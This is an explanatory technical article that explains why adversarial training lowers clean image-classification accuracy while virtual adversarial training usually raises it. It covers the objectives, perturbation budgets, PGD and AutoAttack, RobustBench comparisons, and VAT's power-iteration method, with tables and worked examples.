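# Why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and virtual adversarial training usually does not

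## What the two methods ask a classifier to learn

Adversarial training and virtual adversarial training (VAT) both train a neural network to classify inputs, usually images, so that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Each step of adversarial training searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image with its correct label. VAT does not use the label in its search. It looks for the small change that most alters the network's current prediction, right or wrong, and adds a penalty that grows with how much the prediction changes.

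Both methods descend from experiments on handwritten digits in 2013 and 2014. On photographs, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images by several percentage points. VAT's inventors reported that it raised accuracy on unaltered images. Neither result always holds. Weak adversarial training can raise accuracy, and a penalty much like VAT's lowers it when combined with a strong search.

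### Predictions, losses and accuracy

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, x, and returns a probability for each class. For a photograph of a cat, a ten-class network might give 0.9 to "cat", 0.06 to "dog" and the remaining 0.04 to the other eight classes combined. The class with the highest probability is its answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label, y. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1. Standard training minimises the average of this loss over unperturbed training images.

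Accuracy is a cruder measure because it only counts right answers. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images the network classifies correctly. Papers on VAT mostly report test error, which is one minus clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the network still classifies correctly after the strongest perturbation an attack can find within a fixed limit. A weak attack can miss perturbations that would cause errors, which makes robust accuracy look higher than it is.

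Five data sets recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN holds digits from house numbers in Google Street View pictures, over 600,000 of them according to the data card at Hugging Face.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives the split as 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
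- CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes, with only 500 training images for each.
- ImageNet, in the form that most experiments use, has photographs in 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,431,167 annotated images in the 2012 version.

### How large a small change is

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation r is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each number, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size r may have.

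Two norms are commonly used to measure that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values move by up to 8 brightness steps at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows one value to move through half its range, or all of them to move by about 2.3 steps each. Moving every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Interpreting ε therefore requires knowing the norm, the pixel scale and the image size.

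In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used only a linear function to explain why a change of 8 steps out of 255 can mislead a network. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total increases by εmn, which is about 96m for the CIFAR-10 image. If the directions were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be about 1.7m.

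Earlier experiments are consistent with this. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. The digits became barely readable, but about half still received the right label. Perturbations of only about 0.06, designed to fool a particular network, fooled it every time.

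### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that has since become standard:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max‖r‖≤ε loss(x + r, y)

The maximum inside the average is the inner maximisation, the search for the worst perturbation within the budget. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the search produces. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), still starts from this formula. The budget always includes no perturbation at all (r = 0), so the worst-case loss can never be smaller than the ordinary loss on the same image. A network that drove the worst-case loss close to zero would therefore fit the clean training images as well, which makes the drop in clean accuracy look odd at first. Clean accuracy can suffer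 only if training fails to bring the worst-case loss that low, or if success on the training images does not carry over to new ones.

The inner maximisation has no exact formula for a neural network, so attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs the least computation because it takes only one step. Backpropagation, which computes how the loss depends on the parameters, can also compute how it depends on each pixel value. The attack changes each pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. With an ℓ2 budget, the step is instead the gradient rescaled to length ε. A single step finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear throughout the budget, but can land far from it if the loss curves.

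Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles curvature better because it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. It starts from a random point inside the budget. After each step it projects, which for an ℓ∞ budget means clipping any value that is too far from the original image or outside the valid brightness range. To train on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255.

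The choice of attack matters a lot. One of their networks classified 56.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. Networks trained against the one-step attack with a large budget overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produces, performed poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. With a small budget, the two attacks gave similar results, and the one-step attack was reasonable to train against.

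### Virtual adversarial training

VAT needs a measure of how far one prediction lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities p and q over the same classes,

KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over classes k of pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and positive otherwise. Suppose a two-class network predicts (0.9, 0.1) at an image and (0.6, 0.4) at a perturbed copy. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.226. The order of the predictions matters, since swapping them gives 0.311.

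Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, set out the objective in full. With p(x) for the network's prediction at x, it is:

minimise over θ: the average of loss(x, y) + α × the average of max‖r‖₂≤ε KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r))

The ordinary loss covers the labelled images, while the smoothness penalty can cover every image because it does not use y. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Miyato and colleagues left it at 1 throughout and tuned only ε. In each update, the algorithm holds p(x) fixed and changes only the prediction at the perturbed copy. The current prediction stands in for a true label, so they call it a virtual label. The algorithm approximates r, usually with a single gradient computation from a random starting direction.

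The worst-case term in adversarial training is a KL divergence, as it is in VAT, but with the true label in place of the network's own prediction. If the true label is written as a distribution with probability 1 on the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the KL divergence from that distribution to a prediction equals the cross-entropy loss. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues made this connection in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), where replacing one term of their objective gives the adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues.

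In the numerical example, if the true class is the one with probability 0.9, the perturbation raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.105 to 0.511, and both methods treat it as harmful. If the true class is the other one, the network is wrong about the original image, and the perturbation moves it towards the right answer, cutting the loss from 2.303 to 0.916. Adversarial training would not choose that perturbation, because it searches for changes that increase the loss. The VAT penalty, however, is 0.226 in both cases. A network that answered (0.5, 0.5) to everything would have a smoothness penalty of zero, but its worst-case loss in adversarial training would be 0.693 on every image. VAT gets information about the right answers only from the ordinary loss on unperturbed images.

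This alone may not explain the whole difference, because the two divergences become more alike during training. As a network grows confident and correct on its labelled training images, its predictions on them, which serve as the virtual labels, approach the true labels.

### From lower test error to robustness

The first researchers to train on adversarial examples hoped to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a continually updated pool of these examples into the training data of a small MNIST network. Test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using dropout, two common ways to reduce overfitting. The error fell only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers, and their method of searching for adversarial examples was too slow for wide use.

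The one-step attack required little enough computation to make adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and perturbed copies, and their network's MNIST test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then tried a larger network, which overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training and a new rule for when to stop training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs. Its error on one-step adversarial examples also fell, from 89.4% to 17.9%. But in their analysis of the linear case, they warned that adversarial training worsens underfitting when a model already cannot fit its training data well.

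Miyato and colleagues continued this line of work in 2015, when they presented VAT as a remedy for overfitting. Because the method did not need a label for every image, they could apply it to data sets in which most images are unlabeled. They chose ε by its results on held-out clean images, so they would have rejected a value that lowered clean accuracy in favor of one that did not.

Mądry and colleagues instead wanted networks that would withstand any perturbation within a stated budget, and their paper opens with the examples of self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. They treated the budget as part of the specification and did not adjust it to suit clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for standard training. Miyato and colleagues reported in 2017 that VAT reduced test error on the same data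 set from 6.67% to 5.81%, using a different network.

Clean accuracy usually goes down with adversarial training and up with VAT, even though both methods train a network to give steady answers around each training image and their formulas are similar. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were few, most clearly on MNIST. With the full data sets it lowered clean accuracy, and the drop grew with the allowed change to each image. The early hope of a gain came from a popular view, described in the paper, of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of images to the training set. On this view the most confusing copies are also the most instructive, so clean accuracy should rise. Mixing clean images back into the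 training batches did not prevent the drop, so the ordinary loss term in VAT's objective cannot by itself explain why VAT avoids it.

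## Adversarial training on photographs: how much accuracy is lost

The loss of clean accuracy is easiest to see when only the perturbation budget varies, as in a 2018 experiment by Tsipras and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, they used one small residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its own input. They trained it once on unperturbed images and once against PGD at each of six budgets. The network is dated now, but comparisons between published models rarely hold everything but the budget fixed.

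Standard training gave a clean accuracy of 92.20%. The table shows the other results, in per cent. In the "mixed" runs, half of each training batch was unperturbed images. The robust accuracies in each row are for that row's budget.

| Budget | Clean, PGD training | Clean, mixed | Robust, standard training | Robust, PGD training | Robust, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 89.64 | 90.13 | 0.99 | 69.92 | 69.10 |
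| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 86.54 | 88.27 | 0.08 | 57.79 | 55.60 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 79.57 | 84.72 | 0.00 | 41.93 | 37.56 |
| ℓ2 20/255 | 91.77 | 92.04 | 45.60 | 84.70 | 83.94 |
| ℓ2 80/255 | 88.38 | 88.95 | 8.80 | 68.69 | 67.29 |
| ℓ2 320/255 | 75.75 | 81.74 | 3.30 | 39.76 | 34.45 |

Each doubling of the ℓ∞ budget slightly more than doubled the loss of clean accuracy, from 2.6 points to 5.7 and then to 12.6. Training with the smallest ℓ2 budget reduced the number of correct answers on the 10,000 clean test images by only 43 and increased the number under attack by 3,910. The largest ℓ2 budget lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points.

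Mixing in unperturbed images recovered some of the lost clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy. At 4/255, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 2.2. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by 5.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 4.4, which still left clean accuracy 7.5 points below standard training. Tsipras and colleagues describe the trade-off as roughly proportional. This fits the table, although the gain in clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy lost was somewhat larger at 8/255.

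On MNIST's handwritten digits, unlike on photographs, adversarial training with a small budget did not lower clean accuracy. Standard training gave 99.31%, PGD training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 gave 99.36%, and mixed training gave 99.43%. The rise under PGD training amounts to five images out of 10,000, and a different random start to training could produce as much, so it is safer to read it as no loss than as a gain. Larger ℓ∞ budgets lowered clean accuracy under PGD training to 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3. With ℓ2 budgets of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the figures were 99.41%, 99.24% and 97.79%.

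Even so, the absence of loss at 0.1 is remarkable, because 0.1 is more than 25 brightness steps out of 255, three times the largest ℓ∞ budget in the CIFAR-10 runs. Training with a budget of 0.3, more than 76 steps, lowered clean accuracy less than training with 2 steps did on CIFAR-10, and it raised robust accuracy at 0.3 from zero to 89.92%. The loss is probably small because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a change of 0.3 does not make ink look like background. Photographs have no such margin, since much of what distinguishes a cat from a dog is faint differences in texture and shade. The loss therefore depends on the data set and the number of training images as well as the budget.

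### Comparing ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets

The two halves of the table use different norms. Changing each of n values by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√n. For a CIFAR-10 image √n is about 55.4, so ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 allow maximum lengths of 0.43, 0.87 and 1.74. Larger images allow longer perturbations for the same change per pixel. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 allows a length of 6.1.

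Adversarial training with the ℓ2 budget of 320/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points, compared with 12.6 for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ℓ2 budget limits perturbations to a length of 1.25, while the longest perturbation inside the ℓ∞ budget has a length of 1.74. The ℓ2 budget still lowered accuracy more because an attack's strength doesn't depend on length alone. An ℓ2 attack can concentrate its changes on the pixels that affect the network most, whereas the ℓ∞ budget limits the change to every pixel equally.

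A linear approximation gives a better exchange rate. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, and the worst ℓ2 perturbation raises it by ε times the Euclidean length of g. The two do equal damage when

ε(ℓ2) = ε(ℓ∞) × (sum of absolute entries of g) / (Euclidean length of g)

The ratio on the right reaches 55.4 only when all entries of g have the same size. It is about 44 if they follow a bell curve around zero, and lower still if a few pixels dominate. PGD training gave a robust accuracy of 68.69% at an ℓ2 budget of 80/255 and 69.92% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, which is 40 times smaller. With both budgets four times larger, at 320/255 and 8/255, the accuracies were 39.76% and 41.93%. The ℓ2 budget was slightly harsher in both pairs, which fits a conversion rate somewhat under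 40. At that rate, the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 used in most CIFAR-10 comparisons is about as severe as an ℓ∞ budget of a little over 3/255.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tsipras and colleagues measured robust accuracy with PGD, and a stronger attack might have found more errors. Since 2020 most researchers have used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled to test different defences in the same way. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes the four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that need no hand-chosen step size; one raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a loss computed from the differences between the network's class scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, so a defence cannot defeat it merely by making the gradients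 useless. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

The attack used for testing can change measured robust accuracy by many points. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a modified one-step attack at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The same experiments also tested the effect of the budget on a much larger network, a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers deep and ten times the usual width). Its clean accuracy was 89.02% at 2/255, 85.71% at 4/255 and 79.81% at 8/255, each within a point of the 2018 figure.

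High clean accuracy can also mean that adversarial training has failed. Training with the plain one-step attack at 8/255 left clean accuracy at 84.89%, five points higher than with the modified version, but AutoAttack then fooled the network on every image.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare published defences. Its maintainers felt that thousands of papers on the subject had not made clear which methods worked. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack had improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications. Researchers can also submit results from attacks tailored to one defence. One such attack cut the robust accuracy of MeanSparse, a 2024 model, from 75.28% to 73.10%.

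As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. They trained it with an additional 300 million synthetic images. The network from Mądry and colleagues was near the bottom of the list, with 44.04% robust accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10 from standard training was last, with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy.

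### The gap across 186 published models

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) estimated what the 186 models in four RobustBench rankings would have scored without their defences, which the leaderboards don't show. The baseline for each model was the published accuracy of its architecture under standard training, taken from public model collections and the papers that introduced the architectures. Bunzel found a figure for the same architecture for 90 models and used a related architecture for another 94, such as WideResNet-40-8 for WideResNet-70-16. Two models had no match. The gaps below are the mean number of points by which clean accuracy fell short of the baseline.

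| Data set and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap, same or similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

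Bunzel also compared every model with the best standard classifier on each data set and found gaps of 12.0, 7.7, 29.5 and 17.9 points. These gaps are less useful here because they include any accuracy the defended networks lose by having a weaker architecture.

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is almost certainly too high. Bunzel lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. Bunzel's CIFAR-100 baseline for WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The largest gap in the CIFAR-100 ranking, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same mistake, because RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy, and those two numbers also add up to 95.34. The mean of 14.0 points from exact matches avoids this problem,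 but it comes from only ten models.

Bunzel counts two models that exceed their baselines, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and one by 0.39 points on ImageNet. The ℓ2 version of MeanSparse should be counted too, since it is 0.17 points above its baseline. None of the three is good evidence that adversarial training no longer lowers accuracy. Both CIFAR-10 models are compared with the substitute baseline of 95.34%, and both would fall below the 96.00% that the smaller WideResNet-28-10 reaches with standard training. Among the ℓ2 models whose baseline is an exact match, the closest is still 0.84 points below it. For ImageNet, Bunzel used accuracies from the original training recipes, although improved recipes exist for the same architectures, and the 0.39-point margin may well disappear against a baseline trained with one of them.

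Baselines for a single architecture can differ by more than these margins. RobustBench lists its standard WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78% clean accuracy, 1.2 points below Bunzel's figure for the same architecture. The training recipe alone can account for a difference that large, so a gap of half a point in either direction means little.

The CIFAR gaps are probably too small, because about a quarter of the models in the ranking with the 8/255 budget used additional training data and the standard baselines for their architectures did not. A fair comparison would give the standard network the same extra images. This problem affects ImageNet less, since 29 of the 30 models there used no additional data.

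Some entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking are also defences that do not work. Four have robust accuracies below 2%, with clean accuracies between 89% and 94%. They narrow the mean gap by less than 0.2 points, but they do affect the extremes. The smallest gap among exact matches, 2.18 points, belongs to a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy is only 1.35%. When substitutes are included, the smallest gap is 0.11 points, for an ensemble of an adversarially trained network and a standard one.

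Such ensembles can be a sensible way to recover accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists one with 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. But much of their clean accuracy comes from a component that was not trained on perturbed images, so they provide little evidence about how adversarial training affects a network.

The average loss at 8/255 is 7.6 points, compared with 12.6 points in the 2018 experiment with the same budget. Networks grew larger, training sets gained extra images and training recipes improved in between, and we cannot tell from the comparison across published models how much each change contributed. Both losses are substantial, and in both sources the loss is smaller under the milder ℓ2 budget.

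### Stronger models since 2024

VanillaBench includes no model newer than 2024, and the RobustBench rankings had none either in April 2026. Stronger ones do exist. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They used 50 million synthetic images. Under AutoAttack their largest network gave these results:

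| Data set and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% |

These numbers should be compared with the accuracy of the same transformer after standard training on the same 50 million images, which Wu and colleagues do not give. Comparing them with the WideResNet-28-10 baselines of 96.00% and 80.75% would suggest almost no loss, but the best standard classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100. The synthetic images clearly help adversarial training a great deal. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer adversarially, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy with the CIFAR-10 images alone and 94.40% when nine in ten of its training images were synthetic. Standard training might also have gained from the synthetic images.

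Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used the image generator's internal representations as well as its images. The generator is a diffusion model, which forms these representations of what images contain as it learns to remove noise from them. Huang and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the classifier's representation of a perturbed image towards the generator's representation. With the smaller transformer on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. Clean and robust accuracy can evidently rise together when the training signal improves, even though a larger budget lowers clean accuracy.

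Newer evidence on ImageNet shows less change. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used adversarially trained networks, including a ConvNeXt-L with 78.8% clean accuracy and 60.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. The most robust ImageNet model in VanillaBench has almost the same clean accuracy, 78.80%, and a robust accuracy of 62.12%.

Using more computing power to raise robust accuracy requires very large increases. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still calls the 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues the state of the art on CIFAR-10, although Wu and colleagues had reported a higher robust accuracy. Training that 2024 network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The trend that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their results levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, and reaching that level would take on the order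 of 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the loss without extra data. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified training images that a network classifies correctly but that a perturbation only a tenth of the usual maximum size can push into another class. When they weakened or removed the perturbations on those images during training, robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved with a suitable choice of perturbation. When they did the same to the remaining images, robustness dropped sharply. If this holds generally, ordinary adversarial training loses more clean accuracy than its robustness requires.

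Their method recovered a modest amount of the lost accuracy. It uses smaller perturbations on borderline images and adds a term that encourages consistent predictions on blends of perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. Bunzel's baseline for that network is 93.02%, so about nine of the ten lost points remained. The gain in clean accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100, from 56.56% to 58.53%, but an earlier method in the same comparison, which also rewards consistent predictions, had already reached the same figure.

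## Virtual adversarial training with all labels: the algorithm and its gains

In 2017, Miyato and colleagues used VAT on CIFAR-10 with a label for every training image, and it raised clean accuracy by almost one percentage point. They used no extra unlabelled images, so the gain must come from the smoothness penalty itself. The penalty's effect depends on how VAT searches for its perturbation.

### From the KL divergence to an eigenvector

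Let D(r) be KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)), the change in the network's prediction when the image moves from x to x + r. Following the gradient at the original image, as the one-step attack does, fails for D. Because D is zero at r = 0 and never negative, r = 0 is a minimum, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction to follow.

The leading term is therefore the second-order one:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0, with one row and one column for each pixel value. Multiplying an eigenvector of H by H only scales it, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. A perturbation of length ε along that eigenvector gives D ≈ ½ε²λ. Among perturbations of ℓ2 length at most ε, the worst is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, scaled to length ε, which gives D ≈ ½ε²λ₁.

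For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries, and the time to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of pixel values. Miyato and colleagues used power iteration instead, which starts with a random unit vector d and repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component of d along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so d gradually turns toward the top eigenvector unless it starts out exactly perpendicular to it.

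Power iteration needs only the product Hd, never H itself. To approximate Hd, take the gradient of D a tiny distance ξ along d, subtract the gradient at r = 0, and divide by ξ. The gradient at r = 0 is zero, so a single gradient computation is enough. With ξ = 10⁻⁶ and one power iteration, the procedure for each image is:

1. Compute the prediction p(x) and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random unit vector d.
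3. Compute g, the gradient of D at r = ξd, by backpropagation.
4. Set r = εg / ‖g‖₂.
5. Update the network to reduce KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) along with the ordinary loss.

The pseudocode in the 2017 paper omits the ε in step 4, though the equations include it. Virtual adversarial training takes at most three times as much computation as standard training. Adversarial training against seven-step PGD needs eight gradient computations per update.

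The update in step 5 treats r as a constant, although r depends on the network's parameters. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues tried including that dependence and found its derivative too volatile for the penalty to work. Holding p(x) fixed as well improved test error further. But in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Terjék (2019) adapted VAT to the part of an image generator's training that compares generated images with real ones, and got the best results by letting both outputs change.

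### Why one power iteration is enough

At r = 0 the Hessian of the KL divergence is exactly the Fisher information matrix, as *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) points out. It has an explicit form:

H = the sum over classes k of pₖ gₖgₖᵀ

where gₖ is the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the pixel values. Each class contributes one direction. A ten-class network therefore has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues, and the number drops to nine because the probabilities must add up to 1. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use this structure to find the top eigenvector exactly, from a matrix with only as many rows as there are classes. Their method needs a separate gradient for every class, whereas a power iteration needs one in total.

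On average, a random direction among 3,072 pixel values has only 0.3% of its squared length in the nine directions that matter. One multiplication by H removes the rest. The result may still mix several eigenvectors, but it is usually close to the worst case. For example, suppose only two eigenvalues matter, one half as large as the other, and d starts with equal parts of their eigenvectors. One power iteration then reaches 90% of the maximum, and two reach 97%.

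The experiments fit this. The penalty that Miyato and colleagues measured rose sharply from zero power iterations to one, then levelled off. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with only 4,000 labels, test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They concluded that λ₁ must be far larger than the second eigenvalue. That may be true, but a handful of eigenvalues of similar size would also make one iteration nearly sufficient. They also warned that one iteration might not be enough for other models and data sets.

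### A worked example with two inputs

Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes that gives the first class the probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)), with weights w = (2, 1). At x = (1, 0), w·x is 2 and p is 0.881. The Hessian H is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, and p(1 − p) is 0.105, so the rows of H are (0.420, 0.210) and (0.210, 0.105). The top eigenvector points along w. It is (0.894, 0.447) at unit length, with eigenvalue 0.105 × 5 = 0.525. The other eigenvalue is zero, because a step along (1, −2) leaves w·x unchanged.

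Now start the power iteration from d = (0.6, −0.8), which is about 80 degrees away from the top eigenvector. Multiplying gives

Hd = (0.420 × 0.6 − 0.210 × 0.8, 0.210 × 0.6 − 0.105 × 0.8) = (0.084, 0.042)

and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.894, 0.447). One step has found the top eigenvector exactly. The same holds for any two-class network, since its Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue.

With ε = 0.5, the perturbation is r = (0.447, 0.224). The quadratic formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.525 = 0.066, but the true value is 0.050. Adding r makes the classifier more confident, raising p from 0.881 to 0.958. The opposite perturbation, −r, lowers p to 0.707 and gives a divergence of 0.086. The quadratic formula gives the same value for r and −r, so which one VAT uses depends on its random start, and half the time it uses r, the milder one. If the first class is the true label, adversarial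 training always uses −r. The two divergences get closer as ε shrinks, and at ε = 0.1 both are within 6% of the quadratic estimate of 0.0026.

### What the penalty favours

For small ε, substituting the maximum into VAT's objective gives:

the average of loss(x, y) + ½αε² × the average of λ₁(x)

When ε is small, only the product αε² matters, so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α. Miyato and colleagues could therefore leave α at 1 and tune only ε. At larger ε the quadratic approximation is no longer accurate, and they advise tuning both.

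In the two-class example, λ₁ equals p(1 − p)‖w‖². Weight decay penalises ‖w‖² regardless of the image, whereas VAT multiplies ‖w‖² by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure. The penalty therefore falls mostly on images near a decision boundary, and training can reduce it by moving the boundary away from them. Greater confidence can also reduce the penalty, so at small ε it need not stop a network from fitting its labels. Doubling both weights in the example raises p to 0.982 and lowers λ₁ from 0.525 to 0.353, even though ‖w‖² quadruples.

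Random perturbation training keeps the same objective but skips the power iteration, so r is a random vector of length ε. Averaged over all directions, rᵀHr is ε² times the sum of H's eigenvalues, divided by the number of input dimensions. Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016), in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, showed that VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue, while random noise penalises the sum of all the eigenvalues. They derived the result for noise using squared differences between outputs, but the algebra is the same for the KL divergence.

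Dividing by the number of inputs makes the random penalty much weaker. In the two-input example it is 0.033, half of VAT's 0.066. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and its Hessian has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so at the same small ε the random penalty is between 1/784 and 1/87 of VAT's. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues searched for the best ε up to 50 for random perturbations, but only up to 5 for VAT.

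This account is somewhat at odds with their claim that λ₁ far exceeds the other eigenvalues. If it does, the sum is almost equal to λ₁, and for small ε the two penalties differ only in strength, which a larger α could offset. Any remaining advantage for VAT would have to come from noise in the random directions or from perturbations too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate.

### Supervised results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

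For MNIST, Miyato and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers, which does not use the arrangement of the pixels. They set aside 10,000 of the 60,000 training images to choose each method's settings, and ran each method ten times from different random starts. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network with nine convolutional layers and dropout, and varied the images with small random shifts and horizontal flips. They again set aside 10,000 training images for validation, and ran each method three times. The table gives test error in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs.

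| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.11 ± 0.06 | 6.67 ± 0.07 |
| Random perturbation training | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 6.30 ± 0.04 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0.79 ± 0.03 | none reported |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | none reported |
| VAT | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 5.81 ± 0.02 |

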